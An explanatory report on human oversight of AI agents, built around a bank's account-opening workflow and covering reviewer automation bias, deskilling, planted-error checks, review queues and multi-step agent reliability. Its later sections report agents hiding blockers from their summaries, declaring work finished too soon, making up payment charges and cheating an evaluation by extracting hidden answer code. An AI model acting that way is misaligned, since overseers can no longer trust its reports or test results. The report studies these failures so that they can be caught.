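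Even the physicians became more deferential if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. This supports asking reviewers to record a judgement first. But when Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 US clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders wasn't statistically significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

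The two results are compatible. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored at least as well as clinicians who used it, so deferring to it usually helped. Deference causes harm when the AI is wrong, and an approval gate exists to catch those cases. Asking officers to judge first could therefore slightly lower their average score while raising the share of errors they catch.

An agent also doesn't provide a fully separate check if it sees the officer's opinion before doing its own analysis. When the clinicians went first, the AI read their answers before giving its own. In a sample of those cases, its output contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

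Most of these studies used written cases or questions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't. There was no detectable difference, so the doctors probably weren't just copying the chatbot, but the comparison didn't measure how many of its errors they would have caught. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also found examples of operators who identified systems' errors, though it described the research overall as mixed.

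Reviewers in these studies benefit most clearly from expertise and from forming a view before seeing the AI's answer. Time probably helps too. The clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent over ten minutes on each case, and in an earlier trial that *AI Consilium* cites, physicians using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. However, neither trial tested the effect of time by giving some doctors more of it than others.

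### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse as people do more reviewing, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which operators practise less as a system does more by itself, so they are less prepared when it fails.

If the argument holds for agents, people who rarely need to correct an agent will tend to approve its work quickly and out of habit, losing track of what it is doing. That can happen in the short term. Over months or years, they will also do less of the underlying work and lose the skill needed to recognise a mistake.

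Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that write summaries that way, and reviewers would then have even less chance of catching errors. The loop is a prediction, and it could happen even if no developer wanted weaker oversight.

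The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the short-term part. Evidence on long-term skill loss is more mixed, and much of the debate concerns colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a live video. A 2025 study in Poland followed 19 experienced endoscopists through 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop.

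In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues didn't find the same effect in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after its removal. The inexperienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but neither group's rate changed significantly after adjustment for differences between patients.

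The Norwegian team suggests that the difference may be due to timing. The Polish study measured unassisted work while the doctors were using AI in other procedures, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after AI use had ended. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest effect, because some of the inexperienced endoscopists did only a few procedures in the last phase.

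Neither study tested people who approve an agent's work. An endoscopist who uses AI still performs the whole procedure, while a bank officer who only reviews files may never again trace a company's owners from scratch. The officer's skills could fade more because they get less practice, but finding out would require a study of reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long process. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that reviewers can't learn, and it is a better reason to test them regularly than to assume their skills will decline.

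### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues want several remedies used together. One type of remedy adds deliberate friction, such as making the reviewer record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or asking what evidence would change their mind. They cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that steps like these can reduce overreliance on AI. But people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

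A warning that points to particular cases may be easier to accept. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's typical accuracy and a traffic light rating its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice, although the uncertainty range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so this was a combination of human and automated review. This approach also depends on those models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

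Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks address fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Helton and Russell (2015) on how rest affects vigilance. Rest can only partly solve the problem, however, because most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session.

To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same proposal, comparing it with the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. This seems sensible, but occasional practice may not be enough, at least while people rely on AI the rest of the time. The Polish endoscopists were still doing some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate fell in those procedures.

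An organisation can measure directly whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in the work they check. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The results also show what share of errors reviewers catch, at least for the kinds of error the organisation thinks to plant.

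The example bank could add eight planted bad files to its daily 400. It should pool several days of results, because eight files are too few for a reliable estimate. An officer who stopped all eight would have a hit rate of 100%, which makes d' infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a hit to the count and one file to the total, which gives 8.5/9, or 94%.

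Planted errors might also improve performance by making errors less rare. Adding 8 planted bad files to 400 files that already contain 8 bad ones lowers β from 49 to 24.5. An officer with a d' of 2 who weighs both kinds of mistake equally would then stop about 27% of the bad files instead of 17%. This would work only if officers treated planted files as seriously as real ones. The bank would also have to keep planted files from leading to real accounts.

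Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. If the bank rewarded officers for spending longer on each file, for example, they could leave files open without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. At the bank, officers wouldn't earn bonuses for opening accounts, and the sales team couldn't penalise them for refusing to open one.

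## When does human review become a bottleneck?

Review becomes a bottleneck when cases reach the reviewers faster than they can examine them properly. Review capacity is the amount of careful review that the available people can do in a given time. The example bank can estimate how much it needs by adding up the minutes for a ten-hour day:

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Minutes each | Hours of review | Reviewers kept busy all day |
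|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 2,400 | 3 | 120 | 12 |
| Review each customer's file once | 400 | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| Escalate 10% of customers | 40 | 15 | 10 | 1 |

The review times are assumptions, and they are longer for escalated cases because those should be the difficult ones. The bank can't always choose the option with the least review time. The EU's new anti-money-laundering rules require a person at step 6 for every customer, so the bank will need about 40 hours of review a day however good the agent is.

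Where the bank does have a choice, the agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 400 files a day, the first would need about 157 reviews and the second about 118.

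### Why average load isn't enough

A team with exactly enough reviewers for the average load will fall behind. If an average of 40 files arrive each hour, four reviewers who average six minutes per file can keep up only if they are never idle. But files arrive in bunches, and some take longer than others. When a quiet spell leaves a reviewer idle, the team can't make up that time later, because it has no spare capacity to clear the backlog.

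Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for building legal duties into an agent's software, estimates the delay with a standard model called the M/M/c queue. The model assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that c reviewers share one queue. The average wait before a review starts is

W = P(wait) ÷ (cμ − λ)

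- λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour.
- μ is the number of cases one reviewer can finish per hour.
- c is the number of reviewers, so cμ is the most the team can finish per hour.
- P(wait) is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy.

P(wait) comes from the Erlang C formula, which uses a = λ/μ (the number of reviewers the work would keep busy) and ρ = a/c (the share of the team's time it would fill):

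P(wait) = B ÷ (A + B), where A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! and B = (aᶜ/c!) ÷ (1 − ρ)

Suppose the bank employs five reviewers. Then λ is 40, μ is 10, a is 4 and ρ is 0.8, so A is about 34.3 and B is about 42.7. P(wait) is therefore 0.55, and W is 0.55/10 of an hour, or 3.3 minutes. If arrivals increase by 20%, to 48 cases an hour, P(wait) rises to 0.90 and the team's spare capacity falls from 10 cases an hour to 2, so W rises to 27 minutes, about eight times as long.

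| Reviewers | Cases per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Cases still undecided after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 80% | 3.3 minutes | 36% |
| 5 | 44 | 88% | 7.2 minutes | 51% |
| 5 | 48 | 96% | 27 minutes | 78% |
| 6 | 48 | 80% | 2.6 minutes | 33% |

The last column includes both the wait and the review. All of these are long-run figures. The 27 minutes would be lower for a team that starts every morning with an empty queue, because a queue this close to its limit takes days to build up fully. It could be higher if the team starts with the previous day's backlog.

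Real queues may also be less regular than the model assumes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study work that an AI drafts and a person checks. Most drafts need only a quick check, but some errors escape and come back later as long repairs. For a single reviewer, the average wait is

W = λ × (average of the squared handling time) ÷ 2(1 − ρ)

Squaring the handling times gives rare long cases a lot of weight in the average wait. Suppose one officer receives three files an hour and needs exactly 15 minutes for each without AI. The average wait is 22.5 minutes. With AI, checking takes 5 minutes, but one file in ten later needs another 80 minutes of repair. The average handling time falls to 13 minutes, so a bank that measured only that would conclude the AI had helped, but the average wait rises to 53 minutes.

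Cases needing review also tend to arrive together, because many of them have the same cause. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model an AI system whose reliability sometimes drops, for instance because the cases it receives have changed. It then makes more errors, and the demand for review rises just when review matters most. If the example bank has two officers for its 40 daily escalations, the average wait is 5 minutes and the officers are idle half the time. If a faulty update doubles the escalation rate to 20%, they have no spare time left and the queue starts to grow. Wang and Rachev note that retraining and replacing a model can take hours or weeks, so the bank may have to operate like this for a while.

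### When review comes too late

The reversibility window sets a deadline for any review that happens after the agent has acted. Suppose the agent opens accounts immediately, a person checks each one afterwards, and a customer can move money out after ten minutes. With five reviewers and 40 cases an hour, an account waits 3.3 minutes on average, and the review takes another six. The average total is under ten minutes, but both times vary, so 36% of accounts have no decision when the window closes. A reviewer who opens one of those files later can report a crime but can't prevent it, so the review no longer serves as oversight for that account.

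Besanson calls escalation structurally too slow if the average wait exceeds the reversibility window. Passing that test is necessary but not enough, since this team passes it and still misses the deadline for more than a third of accounts. A bank should set a limit on the share of late decisions.

A long queue at an approval gate normally causes delay rather than harm. The exception is a gate that lets an action through if nobody answers in time, because actions can then go through without review when reviewers are overloaded. Besanson requires the system to refuse the action instead. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system refuses it if no decision arrives.

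Some decisions must be made too quickly for human review, no matter how many reviewers are available. Instant payments in the EU reach the recipient within seconds, at any hour. Banks used to screen the names on each payment against sanctions lists. They had no time to investigate matches, so they rejected the payments, even though most matches were false. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) therefore requires banks to check their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and to stop screening individual instant payments for this purpose. A person now has time to review a match because the check happens before anyone is waiting for a payment.

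### What it costs to shorten the queue

The simplest remedy is to hire a sixth reviewer, which cuts the average wait at 48 cases an hour from 27 minutes to 2.6. The bank pays another salary and accepts that its reviewers will be idle a fifth of the time, which managers may be tempted to treat as waste.

Hiring more reviewers may not prevent a bottleneck for long if the volume keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) starts from the condition that the number of items times the review time per item must not exceed the reviewers' capacity. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns fields in which anyone can submit material and AI makes submissions easy to produce, such as patent applications. Applications for business accounts may be similar, since anyone can apply and AI can write a front company's documents.

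Sending fewer cases to human reviewers adds no salary costs, but someone bears the consequences of the errors those reviewers would have caught. Wang and Rachev prove that, in their model, the best policy is to escalate fewer cases as the backlog grows and more as the AI becomes less reliable. When volume and unreliability are too high in combination, no policy can maintain safety without an ever-growing queue. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly find that, under congestion, it is rational for reviewers to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each.

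A regulated bank may not be allowed to limit alerts to the number its staff can review. U.S. Bank limited its transaction monitoring alerts based on staffing from 2009 to 2014, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018). Staff tested some transactions just outside the limits and regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of them as suspicious, and in some tests as many as 80%. The bank responded by ending the tests, and it hid the limits from its regulator. When it later reanalysed six months of transactions, it found 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more suspicious activity reports. Its parent company agreed to pay $528 million.

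The concealment made that case worse, but the prosecutors also objected to the limits themselves, because the bank had based them on staffing instead of risk. In Wang and Rachev's model, a missed case has a monetary cost that a firm can weigh against delay. A bank isn't free to make that trade-off under money laundering law. The example bank could still escalate fewer cases if it had evidence that the ones it dropped were low-risk, but it would need to keep testing a sample of them, which U.S. Bank stopped doing.

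Blocking by default stops bad cases but also blocks good ones. If the example bank refused every customer whose file was still undecided after ten minutes, then at 40 cases an hour it would refuse 36% of cases, nearly all of them from honest customers. Doing so would also break the coming EU rule on human intervention, which covers refusals too. Leaving the account unopened until an officer is free avoids both problems, though the customer still has to wait. Automatic refusal suits Besanson's purchase orders better, since an employee can submit the order again.

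The bank can also slow the agent down. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that an organisation add delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the workload exceeds its reviewers' capacity. If 48 customers apply each hour and the bank limits its agent to 40 cases, reviewers keep their six minutes per file, but the backlog grows by 80 applications a day. Slowing the agent therefore works well when applications surge temporarily but badly when the bank is always short of reviewers.

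Faster reviews would help as much as more reviewers. With five reviewers and 48 cases an hour, cutting the average review from six minutes to five reduces the average wait to 2.8 minutes. Better software might make reviews faster. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants found errors faster with an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their accuracy didn't meaningfully change, although their confidence rose.

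Telling people to work faster is riskier. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get less time per application after a promotion. With less time, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### When more review lets more danger through

The queueing formulas assume that a reviewer's four-hundredth decision is as good as their first. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity* and finds that escalating everything can be less safe than escalating less.

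Turan wrote out 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately choosing many hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard, made of fixed rules and a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. The probability that this reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

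r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far and C is their capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C actions. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each action until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50, reliability is 100% up to the 50th action, 60% at the 70th, and 20% from the 90th onwards.

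A dangerous action can therefore get through because the guard never escalated it or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the guard's threshold reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's. Turan tried different thresholds and found the best escalation rate for three capacities:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
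|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula explains most of the last figure. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly among all 125, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 would miss about 36% of them.

Turan simulated reviewer fatigue rather than measuring it in people. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reliability falls with load, so it isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way. The assumed starting reliability is also generous. Anthropic's testers did badly even early in a session, and people who start out unreliable have less reliability to lose. Turan also assumed how fast reliability falls, how low it can go and that it doesn't recover after a break, and the percentages would change with these assumptions.

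The order of reviews also matters. In the model, an extra review does harm only if it comes before a dangerous action and uses up attention the reviewer needed for that action. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end would do no harm and might catch a few of the guard's mistakes. A bank that holds files until the afternoon could sort them this way, but sorting is much harder when an agent waits for an answer after each step.

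The model's result is a reason for the example bank to find out how its own officers' accuracy changes over a shift before it sends them more work, not a recommendation to escalate 72% of its files.

### Limits on each reviewer's load

Several proposals would limit how much each person reviews. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, proposes a similar quota for each shift. Its voluntary self-assessment tool, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), also calls for keeping reviewers free of other tasks while they review and giving rest periods to those who handle high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

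Neither document gives a number for the daily workload limit, and a single number for every kind of work would make little sense. Naito suggests that an organisation plot the daily workload for each type of task against its error rate, including wrong approvals and decisions that it later reversed, and set the limit safely below the point where errors start to rise. This works only if the organisation eventually discovers its errors. A bank may not learn for years, or ever, that it approved a front company.

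Naito would limit the hours people actually spend on review, say to 100 a week for a whole team, and carry unfinished work over to the next week. A limit on the number of files would be less reliable, because a week of unusually complicated files could still overload the team. An hours limit protects the reviewers' attention but doesn't stop the backlog from growing. Naito still thinks this is an improvement, because managers can see a growing backlog and have to deal with it, whereas hurried reviews can go unnoticed.

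Reid and colleagues list measurements that would show whether a limit is working. Queue age, or how long cases have been waiting, gives early warning that decisions may miss the reversibility window. Dwell time, or how long a reviewer spends on each case, can reveal hurried work. If six-minute reviews start to take 40 seconds on busy afternoons, the queue will look healthy only because reviewers have stopped reading the cases.

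Planted errors can also show how many more mistakes reviewers miss when their workload is heavy. Reid and colleagues propose comparing how many errors people catch under their normal workload with how many they catch when they have enough time. The EDPS recommends measuring both accuracy and speed in such tests, and running them only when they won't harm the reviewers' performance or affect the public.

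At the example bank, eight planted files a day would take 48 minutes of review, or 2% of the daily load. The bank could plant half of them early in the officers' shifts and half late. If officers caught 80% early and 60% late, the bank would need about 80 planted files in each half, or roughly four working weeks of planting, to detect the difference reliably. It would then have a rough measurement of the curve that Turan had to assume, and could shorten shifts or move the riskiest files to the morning.

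### Where full review remains practical

People can still review everything when there are few cases, each one matters a lot, and none is urgent. Suppose the example bank finds eight possible sanctions matches a day, and each takes an hour to review. Two officers could handle them with an average wait of about 11 minutes. Both officers could also review every match independently, as the EDPS recommends for high-stakes decisions, which would take 16 of their 20 available hours. A match that arrives late in the day can wait until morning because the account stays closed until then.

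Human review is also less likely to become a bottleneck when the organisation controls the volume of work. Naito gives the example of a hospital whose fixed medical staff use AI for diagnosis. The number of diagnoses depends on the number of patients, not on how fast the AI writes, so training and extra staff may be enough to keep up.

Urgency makes full review expensive even when there are few cases. If one urgent case arrives per hour on average and takes 15 minutes to review, a single reviewer is busy only a quarter of the time, but a quarter of the cases still have to wait. A second reviewer reduces the share of cases that wait to about 3%, but both reviewers would then be idle seven-eighths of the time, and the organisation would have to be willing to pay for that idle time.

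## How reliable are agents over many steps, and how can this be shown?

An organisation that is short of reviewers will want its agent to complete more steps alone. That makes sense only if the agent usually gets through a whole case without a mistake, which is harder than getting one step right. In the simplest model, every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ:

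| Success per step | 6 steps without an error | 50 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 8% |
| 99% | 94% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 95% |

If the example bank's agent got 99% of steps right, it would make at least one mistake in about 23 of its 400 daily files. To get 99% of files entirely right, it could make a mistake in only about one step in 600.

The expected number of files with mistakes depends heavily on what counts as a step. "Identify owners" is one of the bank's six steps, but the agent may need a dozen searches to do it. If a file takes 50 actions and each is 99% reliable, about 158 files a day will contain a mistake.

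### Why the formula is only a starting point

The formula treats every file as equally hard. Suppose instead that 90% of files are easy, with 99.9% success per action, and 10% are hard, with 91%. The average success rate per action is still 99%, but the agent completes about 86% of 50-action files without an error, not 61%. It completes fewer than 1% of the hard files without an error. If the hard files are the companies with several layers of owners, where a criminal is most likely to hide, the agent will get almost all of those files wrong.

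Errors can also be correlated between files. If the agent misunderstands a new type of company, it will probably get every such company wrong, so the bank could see no errors for weeks and then dozens in a day.

The formula also leaves out error correction. If the agent noticed and fixed half of its errors, its success over 50 actions at 99% each would rise from 61% to 78%. A check after each action that caught and fixed 90% of errors would instead raise it to 95%, provided the check didn't miss the same kinds of errors as the agent.

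*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents recover from their own mistakes. The researchers gave six models 184 computer tasks that averaged more than 60 steps, collected 619 failed runs and located the action that ruined each one. They then restarted the agent at that point or up to 25 steps later.

OpenAI's GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start but recovered from only 22% of its own failed states. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 24% of its own. Twenty-five steps after the error, no model recovered in any of 180 attempts. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by then they could no longer see the evidence of the mistake.

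These figures understate how often agents correct themselves, because the sample contained only errors that the agent had failed to undo the first time. Both models are older than the best ones of late 2026. Still, the remaining errors were hard to catch because over four-fifths were mistakes in reading the situation, planning or deciding when to stop, which left the screen looking normal. The median error stayed hidden for 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step.

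In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. The false figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. Correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

Agents improved nearly three times as much when they were told where their error was as when they were told only that they had made one. Even then, the strongest models failed to repair the work more than half the time. A bank officer who sends a file back should therefore say, for example, "this owner is missing from the register extract" instead of "please check again".

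### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday. Researchers therefore run it several times, but Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that the same k trials can answer two different questions. One is whether the agent succeeded at least once, and the other is whether it succeeded every time. If each trial succeeds independently with probability s, then

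P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

P(success every time) = sᵏ

With s at 80% and four trials, the chance that at least one trial succeeds is 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed is 41%. A programmer with a good automatic test may care about the first figure, because they can run the agent four times and keep a version that passes. The bank can't choose the best of four letters after sending them to a customer, so it needs something closer to the second.

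The gap between the two figures also shows whether the agent fails consistently or at random. If it always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, both figures are 80%. Running it twice and comparing the answers may not expose those failures, since it may make the same mistake both times. If its failures are random, a disagreement between two runs is a useful warning.

### What time horizons measure

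The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

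This is very fast progress, but a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that long. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon a lot. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours at 50% success and just over an hour at 80%. If errors arrived at a constant rate, as in the pⁿ model, the 80% horizon would have been about 4.7 hours. Part of the difference may come from the curve METR fits to its data. Some short tasks may also be hard for the model for reasons unrelated to their length.

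The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

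A bank also can't treat a time horizon as the length of a shift an agent could work. METR's explanation, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares the horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time, not what an experienced employee who knows the organisation could do. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and goals that a computer can't score. In the November update, models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

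### How agents do on real work

Agents do less well in tests on work that people actually need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after its training).

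Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the company's data to estimate the horizon at 80% success. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). The true gap may be smaller, because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a different index, not a METR measurement, and some real requests may be impossible for anyone to complete. The gap would have to be far smaller before a bank could use a benchmark horizon to decide how much to delegate.

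The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own everyday work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

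A score of 65% here means the work met 65% of the items on the grading list. Hong, Burnham and Bye explained in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that such work still fails, because Epoch would have rejected or revised it if an employee had submitted it. The missing items may also be the hardest ones. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So an agent that isn't ready for a whole job may be ready for one step of it.

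An agent's score in one field may be a poor guide to its performance in another. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance and law, but judged it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where the most powerful models would be most valuable, which isn't the same as routine compliance work. A bank that wants to know how often an agent fails to identify a company's owner will have to test the agent on the bank's own files.

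### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent usually writes a summary when it finishes a task. Anyone who reads only this summary relies on the agent to detect and report its own problems.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the behaviour depends partly on how an organisation sets up the agent.

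Early users also complained that the models declared tasks complete too soon, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

An agent can also submit incorrect work without hiding anything. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs of coding agents on 50 tasks, in which one of four models submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the problems. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The agent disclosed these failures but misunderstood their cause, and misleadingly presented them as a key finding about the models.

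Some agents pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. A bank that scored its agent by how many files passed a completeness check could have the same problem.

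Suppose the company register is down when the bank's agent reaches step 2. The agent takes the owners from a chart the customer supplied, and its summary lists three owners without mentioning the register. The officer at step 6 sees the same summary they would have seen if the agent had checked the register, so reading it more carefully won't reveal the missed check.

The bank doesn't have to rely on the agent to report failed searches, because the software that runs the searches can record each failure and display it next to the summary. Jarmak applies a similar rule to coding agents, which can report work as ready for verification but not as done. The bank can also test for omissions by blocking access to the register during a trial and checking whether the summary mentions the failed search.

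### How organisations limit the problem today

Many organisations let agents take only a small number of steps on their own. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. Finance and banking was one of the most common fields. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened.

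Stopping after 10 steps limits how far errors can compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, and a person can then correct any mistakes before the next 10. Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately gave up some capability for this kind of control. Several teams released their agents to employees first, because mistakes mattered less with those users and someone was available to notice them.

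Teams relied mainly on people to evaluate 74% of the deployed systems, and 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks. This is understandable when no benchmark resembles the work. But if the people checking miss most errors, as Anthropic's testers did, a team can believe its agent is much more reliable than it is.

Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and events, so the sample isn't representative, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when the leading models were much weaker than they are now, so organisations may well let agents run for longer today.

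### How an agent can earn more autonomy

A cautious organisation can collect evidence in stages and delegate more at each stage. At the example bank, the letters at step 5 are a good candidate for delegation because the law doesn't require a person to approve them, although the bank can't take back a letter once it is sent.

The bank could start by running the agent in shadow mode. The agent drafts every letter, but staff still write and send their own, so a bad draft harms nobody. Someone then compares the two sets of letters. This stage can't show how customers would respond to the agent's letters or how the agent would handle their replies.

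The bank can then begin a limited release, in which the agent might send up to 40 letters a day, only to domestic companies with a single owner, while staff approve the rest. If that goes well, the bank can widen the release and have staff read a random sample of the letters after they are sent. Utah has used a similar sequence for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Jarmak recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence for another, so writing good letters wouldn't count as evidence that the agent can rate risk.

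How many good letters are enough? If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives approximately

q = 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n after n independent cases with no errors. If the bank checks 300 letters and finds no errors, it can say that the error rate is probably under 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. If the bank finds one error in the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and it would need around 475 letters in total, with only that one error, to bring the bound back under 1%.

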